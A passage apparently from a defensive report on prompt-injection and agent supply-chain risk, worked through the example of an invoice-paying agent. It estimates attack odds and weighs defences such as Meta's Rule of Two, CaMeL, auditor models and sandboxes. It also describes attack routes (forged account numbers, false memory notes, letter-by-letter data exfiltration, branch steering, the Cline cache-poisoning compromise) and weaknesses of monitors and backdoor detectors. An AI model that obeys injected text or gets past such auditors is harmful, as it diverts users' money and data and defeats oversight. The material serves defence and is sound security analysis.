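Now suppose a fraudster sends the same email to 200 companies that all use the same model, and there is a 0.5% chance that the model has the weakness the email exploits. In the simplest case, the attack works either on every copy or on none. The expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of any success is now 0.5%, and a success means all 200 companies lose money at once. This difference would matter a lot to an insurer or a software vendor. The clerk can infer little about next year from a year without an incident,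 because a single new attack can change the odds for everyone who uses her model.

Real attacks fall between these extremes. Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine-learning developers, reports that when the US AI Safety Institute repeated its hijacking attacks several times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, two tries would have raised the rate to 82%. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks almost always worked and others almost never did.

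A fraudster can also practise on their own copy of the agent, where the clerk's company sees none of the failures, and send only the attacks that work. At a success rate of 0.5%, they would need about 200 drafts on average to find one. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the models they had originally worked against, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If each email has a 50% chance of working, sending two gives a 75% chance that at least one works. For an attacker who prepares, 50% is a better starting estimate than 0.5%, though it is probably too high because the reruns used exactly the same task and conversation as before, which a fraudster targeting the clerk would have to guess.

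Some risk also remains when the measured rate is zero. In the test that Anthropic commissioned, outside testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, in which software, instead of the user, reviews each action. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. With a result of zero, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of independent attempts, which gives 0.4%. If the ten repeats of a scenario usually turn out alike, though, there are effectively only 72 independent attempts, and the limit is about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, which the testers had tuned on an older model. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger later succeeded against the same model and mode in three or four runs out of five.

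### From hostile content to a lost payment

An injection that redirects the agent doesn't necessarily cost the company anything. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend drawing an attack as a graph, in which each arrow from one step to the next carries the technique used and the conditions it needs. A simple version for the clerk has four steps, to which the company can attach probabilities. These are again invented:

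- 2% of tasks meet hostile content.
- 5% of those redirect the agent.
- The agent has permission for 50% of the actions that result.
- Nobody stops 80% of the permitted actions.

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.0004

That is 0.04% of tasks. If the clerk's agent handles 2,500 invoices a year, she should expect about one event a year.

The estimate is the product of its inputs, so doubling any input doubles the result. The input that matters most is therefore the one whose true value could be furthest from the guess. The next table changes one input at a time across a range that seems plausible for the clerk.

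| Input | First guess | Plausible range | Expected events in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task meets hostile content | 2% | 0.2% to 10% | 0.4 to 20 |
| Content redirects the agent | 5% | 0.5% to 50% | 0.4 to 40 |
| Agent has permission | 50% | 5% to 100% | 0.4 to 8 |
| Nobody stops the action | 80% | 10% to 100% | 0.5 to 5 |

The redirection rate has the widest range because the company doesn't know how well its attackers prepare. The company can do little about that, but it can lower either of the last two inputs to the bottom of its range by changing permissions and checks.

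One easy mistake with such a chain is to count a safeguard twice. The 7.6% success rate for OpenAI's Operator in *RedTeamCUA*, for example, is already based on the assumption that a user refuses harmful actions, so a company that used it for the second step shouldn't reduce it again in the fourth. Another is to take each input from a different kind of attack. An injection that asks for a slightly different payment is more likely than a crude one to redirect the agent, stay within its permissions and get past the clerk, so multiplying averages would understate the danger of that attack.

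The forged account number shows how far off the average can be. The agent is supposed to copy the number from the invoice, so the probability of the second step is close to 100%. Even if forged invoices were a tenth as common as the hostile content in the example, the same calculation would give eight events in 10,000 tasks instead of four.

The company can gradually replace its guesses with data. It can count the fraudulent invoices in last year's mail and check the settings to see what the agent is allowed to do. IT staff could test a copy of the agent with realistic false invoices, then put a few wrong account numbers in a practice batch to see whether the clerk notices. She may not, since paid testers in a study by Anthropic caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose metrics that a company can compute from an agent's logs, including an "Unsafe Action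 Rate".

### Damage depends on authority

The likelihood of an attack depends partly on the attacker. The worst damage it could do depends on what the agent can reach, so an estimate should start with every login, key and open connection the agent can use, including those its task doesn't need. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

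The clerk's task requires the agent to read supplier records and prepare payments. If the IT department connected the accounting server with an administrator's login, the agent might also be able to change suppliers' stored bank details and release payments itself. The task doesn't need these extra permissions, and with them an attack could lead to payments the clerk never sees, when the worst outcome would otherwise be a bad batch that she could still reject.

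Removing excess authority doesn't stop an attacker from choosing the arguments of a tool the agent needs, such as the account number for a payment. For each tool, the company should ask what would happen if the agent called it with the most harmful arguments the harness would accept.

| Tool | Arguments an attacker would choose | Worst result | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare a payment | Account number, amount | Money goes to a fraudster | Yes before the clerk releases the batch, often not afterwards |
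| Send an email | Recipient, attachment | A stranger gets the supplier list | No |
| Update the spreadsheet | Cell contents | Wrong balances, or text that misleads the purchasing agent | Usually, from an earlier version |
| Save a supplier note | Account details | Repeated payments to the wrong account | It can delete the note, but may not recover the payments |

Reversibility should have its own column because it determines how much time the company has to respond. Anthropic used a similar idea to grade harm in real Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10. A 0 was a fully reversible action within the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 was harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

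Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by damage. If a diverted payment costs $8,000 on average and the clerk has one such event a year, the expected loss is $8,000 a year. A false supplier note that diverts three payments before the supplier complains would cost $24,000. These averages help the company set a budget, but they can hide a rare loss that would close it, so the company should also consider the worst result separately.

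### The lethal trifecta

The "lethal trifecta" that Willison saw in the GitHub attack is a quick test for one risk, the theft of private data. An agent is at risk if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding all three together, because no one can reliably stop models from following malicious instructions. Willison considers catching 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security, so he is suspicious of products that claim to do so.

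In September 2025, *The Economist* argued instead that AI engineers should accept some unreliability and build in redundancy, as Victorian engineers did when they couldn't trust their iron. In a post collected in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison replied that an attacker will find the 1% of attacks that gets through. Which argument is stronger depends on the attacker. If pranksters post the same crude text everywhere, cutting the success rate from 5% to 1% prevents four-fifths of the harm. Willison's argument is much stronger when the attacker is a fraudster who can practise in private and discard the attacks that fail.

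It can also be hard to tell whether an agent still has all three capabilities. Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that Claude's chat product could open, to stop attackers from making it put private data in an address. Willison reports that Ayush Paul found Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site whose links let Claude spell out private details one letter at a time, and learned a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

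Recent test results have led to a more basic objection, that models and their safeguards may now be good enough to make the combination safe. After the result of zero in 720, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He cited ordinary-looking setup instructions that lead an agent to run a malicious package, and doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

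Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft, which is its main weakness for the clerk. A fraudster who diverts a payment doesn't need to read private data or send any out.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

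- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a payment. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example by asking a person to approve its actions.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's mail. The designer could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trustworthy senders, or remove B by running it without real data. The designer could restrict C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent's combination of A, B and C can also change during a session. For example, the agent might browse the web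 first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it covers changes of state, but he soon found a problem. Meta's diagram marks an agent as safe if it reads untrusted content (A) and can change things (C) but has no access to private data (B). Willison pointed out that such an agent may still do harm. One possible reply is that B also includes sensitive systems, and so covers anything an attacker could damage by changing it. That answers the objection, but the designer then has to judge what is sensitive, and the rule loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

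Memory can also carry an attack from one session to the next, although Meta's rule treats a new session with an empty context as a fresh start. If the clerk's agent reads invoices on Monday and saves a false note about a supplier, that note can affect the payments it prepares in a new session on Thursday. The rule works for this agent only if the company counts notes based on invoices as untrustworthy input.

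The clerk's agent has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it needs supervision. Her Friday approval counts as supervision, although Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Meta also says that the rule doesn't replace limits on excess privileges, and that some useful agents, such as those that work in the background, will be hard to fit within it. Restricting the clerk's agent to trusted senders would protect it less than it protects the email assistant, because a fraudster may write from a real supplier's account.

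### Ranking the clerk's routes

The inventory ranked the agent's sources by who could change them. Taking likelihood and damage into account as well changes the order, but the new ranking relies on judgement because the company has no measured attack rates of its own.

| Rank | Route | Likelihood | Worst damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forged account number in an invoice | Highest, since it needs one email and no injection | One or more large payments |
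| 2 | False supplier note | Lower, since the agent must save, retrieve and use it | Every payment to that supplier until someone notices |
| 3 | Malicious spreadsheet skill or accounting server | Low in any one week | Everything the agent's logins allow |
| 4 | Relay that alters tool calls | Low for a reputable operator, unknown for others | Any payment, and all the mail the agent reads |
| 5 | Invoice with instructions to send out the mailbox | Low for crude attacks on the newest models, higher for tailored ones | A permanent leak of mail and supplier records |
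| 6 | Instructions on a page found by search | Lowest, since the author doesn't know the task | Anything the agent may do |

The first two routes can begin with the same email. They rank above malicious software, even though it could do more damage, because fraudsters can try them every week at almost no cost and a more resistant model wouldn't stop them.

The company's choices could change the ranking. If the accounting server uses an administrator's login, the third route should move to the top until IT replaces that login, because one malicious update could release payments without the clerk. The fifth route would move up if the clerk's mailbox also held payroll records, since the company could never take those back once they leaked.

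## Choosing defences and knowing what they leave open

A defence can make an attack less likely to redirect the agent, or it can limit what a redirected agent can do. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction between probabilistic controls, such as a classifier that looks for injected instructions, and deterministic ones, such as a network rule that blocks unknown websites. A deterministic control works the same way however convincing the attacker's text is, but it covers only the actions someone wrote a rule for. The clerk's company therefore needs both kinds. Install-time scanners and many injection defences do much worse once attackers adapt to them, so the most informative tests let the attacker try again after each failure.

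### Training the model

Training that teaches a model to rank instructions by source comes with the model, so the clerk's company has nothing to set up. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini with and without this training. In one type of task, they had to get the model to reveal a PIN it was supposed to protect. The attackers revised their attempts as they went and competed for shares of a bounty, usually $510. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task on the trained model. They averaged 52 attempts per task on the trained model and 33 on the original.

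The researchers also trained another model to attack the improved version, and it succeeded more often as training went on. The defence made the improved model slightly less useful. In chat comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, it won 66% of the time instead of 71%.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger effort that trained an attacking model and several defending models together. The attacker earned a reward for causing a failure, such as a successful injection. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task, so they couldn't earn it by refusing everything. OpenAI then used the attacker, GPT-Red, in training GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the new model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and has lost none of its normal capabilities.

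OpenAI measured the 0.05% rate itself, using the attacker it had trained the model to resist. In a test Anthropic commissioned, attacks on the same model succeeded 19.0% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests used different kinds of injection, but the higher one is a reason not to assume the 0.05% rate holds for invoices.

GPT-Red also shows how much an attacker gains by practising. OpenAI used it against an AI-run vending machine in its own office. After trying out attacks on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to sell expensive items for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

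This training doesn't help against forged account numbers or malicious scripts, since neither needs the model to obey an injection.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, doesn't rely on the model to resist. It splits the work between two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. For the clerk's agent, it might work like this:

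1. A planning model sees only her request. It writes a short program to find the invoices due, extract the supplier, amount and account number from each, and prepare the payments.
2. A second model reads the invoices and returns those values. It can't call any tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

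If an invoice contains an instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. The invoice can still supply a false account number. CaMeL's interpreter records that the number came from an email, so the company could block the payment with a policy that allows payments only to account numbers from its confirmed supplier records. This protection depends on someone thinking to write the policy.

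According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo with little loss in the number of tasks completed. AgentDojo's tools have clear names and arguments, such as a function for sending email. CaMeL works less well when the agent has to read an untrusted document to find out what to do next.

An agent that works through the screen seems to need that, since it normally looks at the screen before choosing each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) got around this by having the planner write every branch in advance. The plan has the second model describe the screen, checks whether an expected condition holds (such as a login page showing), and selects one of the prewritten branches. These plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and about half of the steps were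 fallbacks that never ran.

The agent completed far fewer tasks with the defence. The researchers tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 OSWorld tasks, apparently the ones Claude had completed without the defence. The agent completed 62 of them (57%) when the researchers counted the best of five tries, and 31 (28%) on a single try. The single-try figure is more relevant to the clerk, who would not have an agent prepare the same payments five times and then look for the correct batch. The defence also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

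Foerster and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. That figure is based on the best of three tries with the defence and what seems to be a single try without it. When limited to one try in both cases, the small model UI-TARS completed about 22% of tasks with the defence and 24% without it.

The design guarantees that the agent takes only actions in the plan, but the screen's content can still influence which of them it takes. The researchers call this "branch steering". In their example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice gets the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices. Their attacks also got past two further checks they tried, one that compared the screen with the page's code and one that used another model.

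They also had to leave out CaMeL's policies on data. A policy can check the account number in a call to a payment function, but a click specifies only a position on the screen. The clerk's company should therefore have her agent prepare payments through the accounting server, where a rule can check the account number, rather than through a bank's web form.

### Following tainted text through the model

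Taint tracking labels untrusted input and restricts the actions that may depend on it. CaMeL does this outside the model. Jiang and colleagues propose also tracking taint through the model's reasoning. If reasoning based on tainted text led to an action such as sending an email, the system would block the action until someone approved it or cleaned the input.

When a model paraphrases what it reads, the label is lost. Jiang and colleagues suggest keeping a tamper-proof record of where everything came from. This could show that an invoice was in the context when the model proposed a payment, but not whether the invoice affected the choice of payee. It is therefore safest to treat everything the model produces after reading an invoice as tainted. All the clerk's payments depend on invoices, so she would still have to approve every one.

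Jiang and colleagues didn't test the proposal. A narrower version, in which ordinary software tracks only a few important values, such as account numbers and email recipients, seems more practical than tracing the influence of every sentence.

### Approving tools by publisher and version

A signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its instructions are safe. An allowlist limits the agent to tools that someone has approved, and a pin fixes the approved version. The software also has to check that it received that version, as the Plugin4Shell flaw shows.

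Jiang and colleagues' first proposal would make such checks compulsory by limiting agents to tools from a registry that cryptographically verifies publishers. This should prevent most attacks that rely on invented package names or imitations of real tools, as long as the registry keeps impostors out. They also want the registry to verify that providers are what they claim to be in meaning as well as identity, but they don't explain how, and cryptography can't check meaning. They acknowledge that a manipulated agent could still use a verified tool to do harm, as happened in the GitHub attack.

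The clerk's IT department can approve one skill and one server and block installation of anything else. This should not prevent any of her tasks from being completed, and it doesn't require a new kind of registry. A programmer who needs new packages every day would find the same rule much harder to work with.

Allowlists also tend to loosen over time. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

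### Running a skill before installing it

Most scanners read a skill's files. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) introduces SkillDetonate, which instead has an agent run the skill in a sandbox and records what happens at the operating-system level. If the skill creates new instructions while running, the agent follows those too. If the agent opens a sensitive file, such as one with login keys, the sandbox gives it a marker in place of the real contents. SkillDetonate raises an alarm if data from that file goes to an unapproved address, or if the skill writes outside the permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

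SkillDetonate detected 97% of synthetic attacks and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless skills. It detected 87% of real malicious skills. Both detection rates include versions that the researchers had disguised to get past scanners. Checking each skill took about two and a half minutes, compared with 21 seconds for an ordinary scanner.

The 87% detection rate covers only the 622 skills, out of 703, whose harmful effects the researchers could reproduce on Linux. If SkillDetonate had missed the other 81, the rate would be about 77%. The value of an alarm also depends on how common malicious skills are. If 100 of 1,000 skills were malicious, SkillDetonate's detection and false-alarm rates would give 87 correct alarms and 18 false ones. If only ten were malicious, there would be about nine correct alarms and 20 false ones.

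The marker keeps false alarms down. Without it, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks but flagged 16% of harmless skills, because it couldn't distinguish a skill that reads a sensitive file from one that sends the contents away.

The main limitation, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, is that the sandbox reveals only what the agent does. Most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed contained a harmful instruction that the agent read but didn't follow. A different agent, or the same one on another day, might follow it. The test also can't detect a later change to a website the skill relies on, which is how AIR's test skill worked. And a malicious spreadsheet skill could change an account number in the payments spreadsheet, a file it is expected to edit, without breaking these rules.

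*Cloak and Detonate* recommends ordinary scanners as a lightweight first filter and suggests recording a hash of the skill's files when scanning them, then checking it before each use. The hash check would break skills that update themselves, but the clerk's company should want to approve updates anyway.

### Sandboxes and narrow logins

A sandbox limits which files and websites the agent can reach, and a login with narrow permissions limits what it can do in the accounting software. Neither depends on recognising an attack. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a "logged out" mode in which an agent browses without the user's credentials, which would suit the clerk's visits to supplier websites.

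The main drawback is the effort of setting up and maintaining the limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability and many tasks need network access that weakens the isolation. Neither Anthropic nor the Frontier Model Forum reports how many tasks an agent fails to complete because of these limits. The clerk does much the same work every week, so her IT department should be able to identify any permissions it wrongly removed within the first few weeks.

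Even a tightly confined agent can still prepare a payment to the wrong account.

### Asking a person

Requiring a person to confirm each action gives limited protection. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, and once in each session the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than the clerk would be with her employer's money.

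In Anthropic's records of ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention to the plans. The rejections show that users read the plans, but many may happen because users want something done differently, so they don't show that users would notice an attack.

The clerk should therefore get few requests, each about a decision she can judge. If Friday's screen picks out the two suppliers whose account numbers have changed, she can check those changes, whereas a list of 60 payments with an "approve all" button makes it easy to approve everything without checking.

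### Giving the decision to an auditor model

Jiang and colleagues' third proposal is to have a separate model examine each tool call before the harness runs it. The main objection, which they raise when discussing earlier systems of this kind, is that hostile text can mislead both the agent and the auditing model if both have to read it.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that such an auditor can still help. Their auditor was a copy of the model it checked, and it read the whole conversation. Adding it to the trained model lowered the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% (31 of 265 tasks) to 7.1% (19 of 268), though chance may account for some of the difference.

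Keeping the hostile text away from the auditor answers the objection better. Claude Code's auto mode uses an auditor that receives only the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. The harness removes the contents of files and web pages because they may contain injections. It also removes the agent's explanations, because a misled agent could argue for a bad action. Suppose an invoice leads the clerk's agent to try to send the supplier list to a stranger. The auditor never receives the invoice, but it can see that the clerk asked for payments and that the agent is about to email a list to an unknown address.

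Anthropic compared this with other designs. An auditor shown everything was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. An auditor shown only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

| Anthropic's test of the auditor | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff | Blocked 0.4% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
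| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | Blocked 89% |

Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so it is imprecise. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the auditor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

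Zero successful injections in 720 attempts is weak evidence that the auditor works, because it had almost nothing to catch. In the same test, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that auto mode doesn't remove all risk and recommends using it in isolated environments.

Hiding the text doesn't fully answer the objection. An attacker's words can still reach the auditor inside a tool call, for example if the agent copies part of an invoice into an email. The auditor also loses information about where values came from, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the clerk asks the agent to pay what is due and it proposes sending $8,000 to an account, the auditor can't tell from her request or the tool call that the account number is forged.

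Jiang and colleagues would also let their auditor see the "lineage" of the prompt. If that means the prompt's text, their own objection applies. If it means a label that ordinary software produces, such as a note that the account number came from an email and isn't in the supplier records, the auditor gets the missing fact without reading anything the attacker wrote. But software that can produce this label can also block the payment, so the company doesn't need a model to make that decision.

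### A set of defences for the clerk's agent

The forged account number is the most likely attack and the one model-based defences handle worst, so the company should start with a rule about account numbers. The accounting software or the bank should enforce it, since a malicious server or skill could ignore a rule it was trusted to enforce itself.

The company also needs a rule for the agent's supplier notes, because filters that look for unusual text can miss a false memory that reads like a normal one, as Jiang and colleagues warn. The company can forbid the agent to save account numbers in the notes or to use any it finds there. This would hardly affect the agent's work, because it can look the numbers up in the accounting software.

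| Order | Defence | What it mainly stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay only accounts that staff have confirmed by phoning a number already on file | Forged account numbers from any source | Staff confirm a false number, or pay a real supplier too much |
| 2 | Give the agent its own login, which can prepare payments but not release them or edit bank details, and let it email only known suppliers | Most damage by a redirected agent | The agent sends private data to a supplier's account that a fraudster controls |
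| 3 | Drop the relay, approve one skill and one server, and check their files before each use | Altered tool calls, lookalike tools and unapproved updates | An approved add-on was malicious from the start, or relies on a website that changes |
| 4 | Keep account details out of the supplier notes | False notes that divert payments for months | A note makes a dishonest supplier seem reliable |
| 5 | Use a model that resists injection well, with an auditor that doesn't read the invoices | Most injected instructions | A tailored attack leads to an action that looks normal |
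| 6 | Show the clerk new payees and unusual amounts on Friday | Some of the errors that get past the other defences | She approves without checking |

CaMeL isn't on the list because its computer-use version completes too few tasks, but the first defence borrows its idea of checking where an important value came from. If the company can buy a version of CaMeL that works with its accounting server, it should test that version before relying on the fifth defence.

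The invented figures used earlier give a rough idea of the remaining risk. With those figures, forged invoices would divert eight payments in every 10,000 tasks, or two a year for an agent that handles 2,500 invoices annually. At $8,000 each, the expected loss is $16,000 a year. If phoning suppliers catches nine forgeries in ten, the expected loss falls to one payment every five years on average, or $1,600 a year, plus the staff time for the calls.

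The phone calls don't protect the clerk's mail from being leaked, and the company couldn't reverse a leak. The second and fifth defences make a leak less likely, but neither rules it out while the agent can read private messages and write to people outside the company. IT can limit the damage by giving the agent a separate mailbox that receives only invoices, so that a successful attack exposes supplier correspondence rather than all of the clerk's mail.

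## Where the supply-chain model helps and where it falls short

The clerk's company now has an inventory, a ranking of routes and a set of defences. Before anyone relies on them, someone who didn't write them should check which threats the company found by using the supply-chain framework and which it left out because of the framework.

### What the framework adds

The supply-chain model helps mainly by getting people to list the agent's inputs. A company that wrote down "prompt injection" as a single threat might test a few hostile emails and choose a model that resists them. Asking where each input comes from turned up the relay and the supplier notes, which don't look like attack routes.

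Treating text as a dependency also gives the company a reason to manage text the way it manages code. A new line in the clerk's standing instructions can change her payments as much as a new version of the accounting server, so the instructions and the server should each have an owner, and changes to either should need approval.

Separating choosing a tool from running it helps a reviewer match defences to failures. If a company's only defence against bad tools is an approved list, it has addressed how tools are chosen but not harmful calls to approved tools.

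The framework also draws attention to attacks that persist or return through a loop, which many tests leave out. Jiang and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for using closed simulated worlds in which the agent forgets everything between tests. A low attack success rate on such a benchmark therefore does not measure the risk from a false supplier note that stays in the agent's memory.

Jiang and colleagues offer no evidence that teams who use their categories find more threats than teams who don't, so the categories have to be judged by how well they work on real cases. The paper's reproducibility statement refers to experiments and to proofs in an appendix, but the paper contains neither. The appendix is a note about using Gemini to edit the text.

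### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers install on their own computers. In December 2025, its developers added a Claude agent to their GitHub repository to sort incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands while analysing it, according to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that the title of each issue went straight into the agent's prompt. In his own copy of the repository, the agent ran his test code on every attempt, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

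The sorting agent couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the automated job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who got the agent to run code could put altered files in the cache, wait for the publishing job to load them, and steal the tokens needed to publish Cline.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. After several more messages went unanswered, he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw.

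The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats the grith.ai blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

| Step | Place in the framework | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The sorting agent reads a stranger's issue title | Data, within the session | Keeping strangers' text away from an agent that can run commands |
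| The agent runs the stranger's code | Tool, invocation | Letting the agent only read files and reply |
| The publishing job loads altered files from the cache | None, since this job is an ordinary program | Building releases without the shared cache |
| Someone publishes with a stolen token | None | Revoking the right token |
| A programmer installs the altered version | Tool, implementation, though the package is itself an agent | Installing only a version that someone has reviewed |

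The framework connects the first row with the last. A company that modelled prompt injection and package security separately could easily miss that a stranger's sentence might lead to software being installed on thousands of computers. But the framework leaves out the third and fourth rows, and Cline could have broken the chain at either. The Viral Agent Loop doesn't cover them, because it requires a second agent to read what the first one wrote.

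The evidence that the intruder entered through the sorting agent is good but incomplete. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February. He says the entry point is unclear but calls the agent the most obvious one. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an independent reconstruction, attributes the theft to injected issue titles and dates it to 27 January, almost two weeks before Khan went public. It finds the evidence consistent with a security researcher's demonstration rather than a malicious campaign. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline's own program file was identical to the one in the previous release.

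Cline now publishes each version with a signed record that links it to a specific release job and state of the source code. Such a record would have exposed the February version, which did not come from an authorised job. It would help less against someone who altered files inside a genuine job, because the record would still be correct. Cline has separately blocked that attack by no longer using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials.

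The clerk doesn't use Cline, but the maker of her accounting server could run a similar agent on its repository. A stranger could then post text that manipulates that agent and gets malicious code into an ordinary update. The update would reach her laptop without her own agent ever reading the stranger's text. Her company can ask the maker whether any agent that reads public text could gain access to its publishing credentials.

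### Barclay's objection

Barclay finds the framework helpful for clarifying what an attacker can do. His objection is about how a defender who finds a changed file decides whether it is dangerous.

In his example, an attacker already has access to an employee's computer and wants to steal data from a company database. The employee often uses Claude Code. The attacker adds a skill that looks for computers on the network that might host the database and saves a list of them. The attacker also adds one line to the instruction file of a project where the employee regularly starts sessions. In the next session there, the agent reads the line and runs the skill in the background while it does what the employee asked.

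Security software would probably record three file writes, one each for the skill, the instruction file and the list. Each record gives the file's location and the program that wrote it, but not the text, so no one could tell the attacker's line from an honest edit using these records alone. Companies also often filter them before they reach the security team.

Barclay then supposes that the defenders can see exactly which lines changed. They still can't be certain what the agent will do, because the skill may refer to other files or websites, and the agent may interpret the same words differently in another session. The agent may also be more likely to run the skill if the employee's earlier sessions contained similar actions.

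Defenders don't need that much certainty to respond, though. If nobody on the staff can explain a line that launches a search of the network, they should remove it regardless of what the agent would have done. Barclay's objection matters more afterwards, when they have to find out what the agent did.

For that, he wants companies to read changes to files, the agent's own records of its actions, and the prompts together. In his example, these records could show that the employee asked for ordinary programming work, that the session loaded the new line, and that the agent then searched the network. He also suggests comparing each session with the same user's earlier sessions, much as companies look for employees who misuse their access.

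Barclay reports no tests of this proposal, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. His employer, Origin, also has a commercial interest in concluding that existing monitoring isn't enough. The proposal is still sensible for the clerk, whose agent does similar work every week, because a search of the network would stand out. But a forged account number would not stand out, because the prompt, files and tool calls would differ from those of any other Friday by only a few digits.

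Barclay also says that all the attacks he lists, including those through web pages, involve file changes. That is doubtful for an agent with access to online services. A supplier's website could get the agent to redirect a payment through the accounting server without changing any file on the laptop except the agent's transcript.

The combined records would also help with recovery. In *When AI Agents Become the Supply Chain*, written for the security vendor Prompt Security, Abutbul (2026) points out that restoring a changed instruction file doesn't restore the session. The agent may already have acted on the false text or saved part of it to memory, so the company also has to restart sessions and review what happened while the file was wrong.

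### Whether findings carry over to other machines

Barclay goes further and argues that no evaluation of a particular setup can generalise to other setups, because an agent assembles its context from whatever is on the computer and interprets it probabilistically.

Benchmark results suggest this is too strong. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform*, the large gap in attack success rates between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed when the researchers moved both models to a different harness. An average over many tasks can hold across setups even if nobody can predict a single session. Findings about code-enforced limits can generalise too. If a setting turns off approval in one version of a harness, it should do the same on every computer that runs that version.

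His argument is much stronger for a single file. Even if the clerk's company knows that a model resists 90% of attacks, it can't tell whether a particular line in her instruction file will cause harm on her laptop, because that depends on the other text the agent reads and the tools it has.

Monitoring may transfer between models less well than attack rates do. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 records of agents running on six models. Half the records contained simulated attacks, and Sanna trained detectors to recognise them from patterns such as timing, the order of actions and the amount of data handled. Detectors trained on one model were right 92.7% of the time on that model but only 49.2% of the time on the others, about the same as guessing.

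Training the detector on all the models and specifying which one it was monitoring raised accuracy to 90.6%, so a fairly simple change mostly fixed the failure to generalise. These figures may be optimistic because Sanna checked that every simulated attack measurably changed the agent's behaviour, and a careful attacker would try to avoid measurable changes. If the clerk's company changes her model, it should assume that its monitoring needs new data.

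### Sources nobody can vet and users who mean harm

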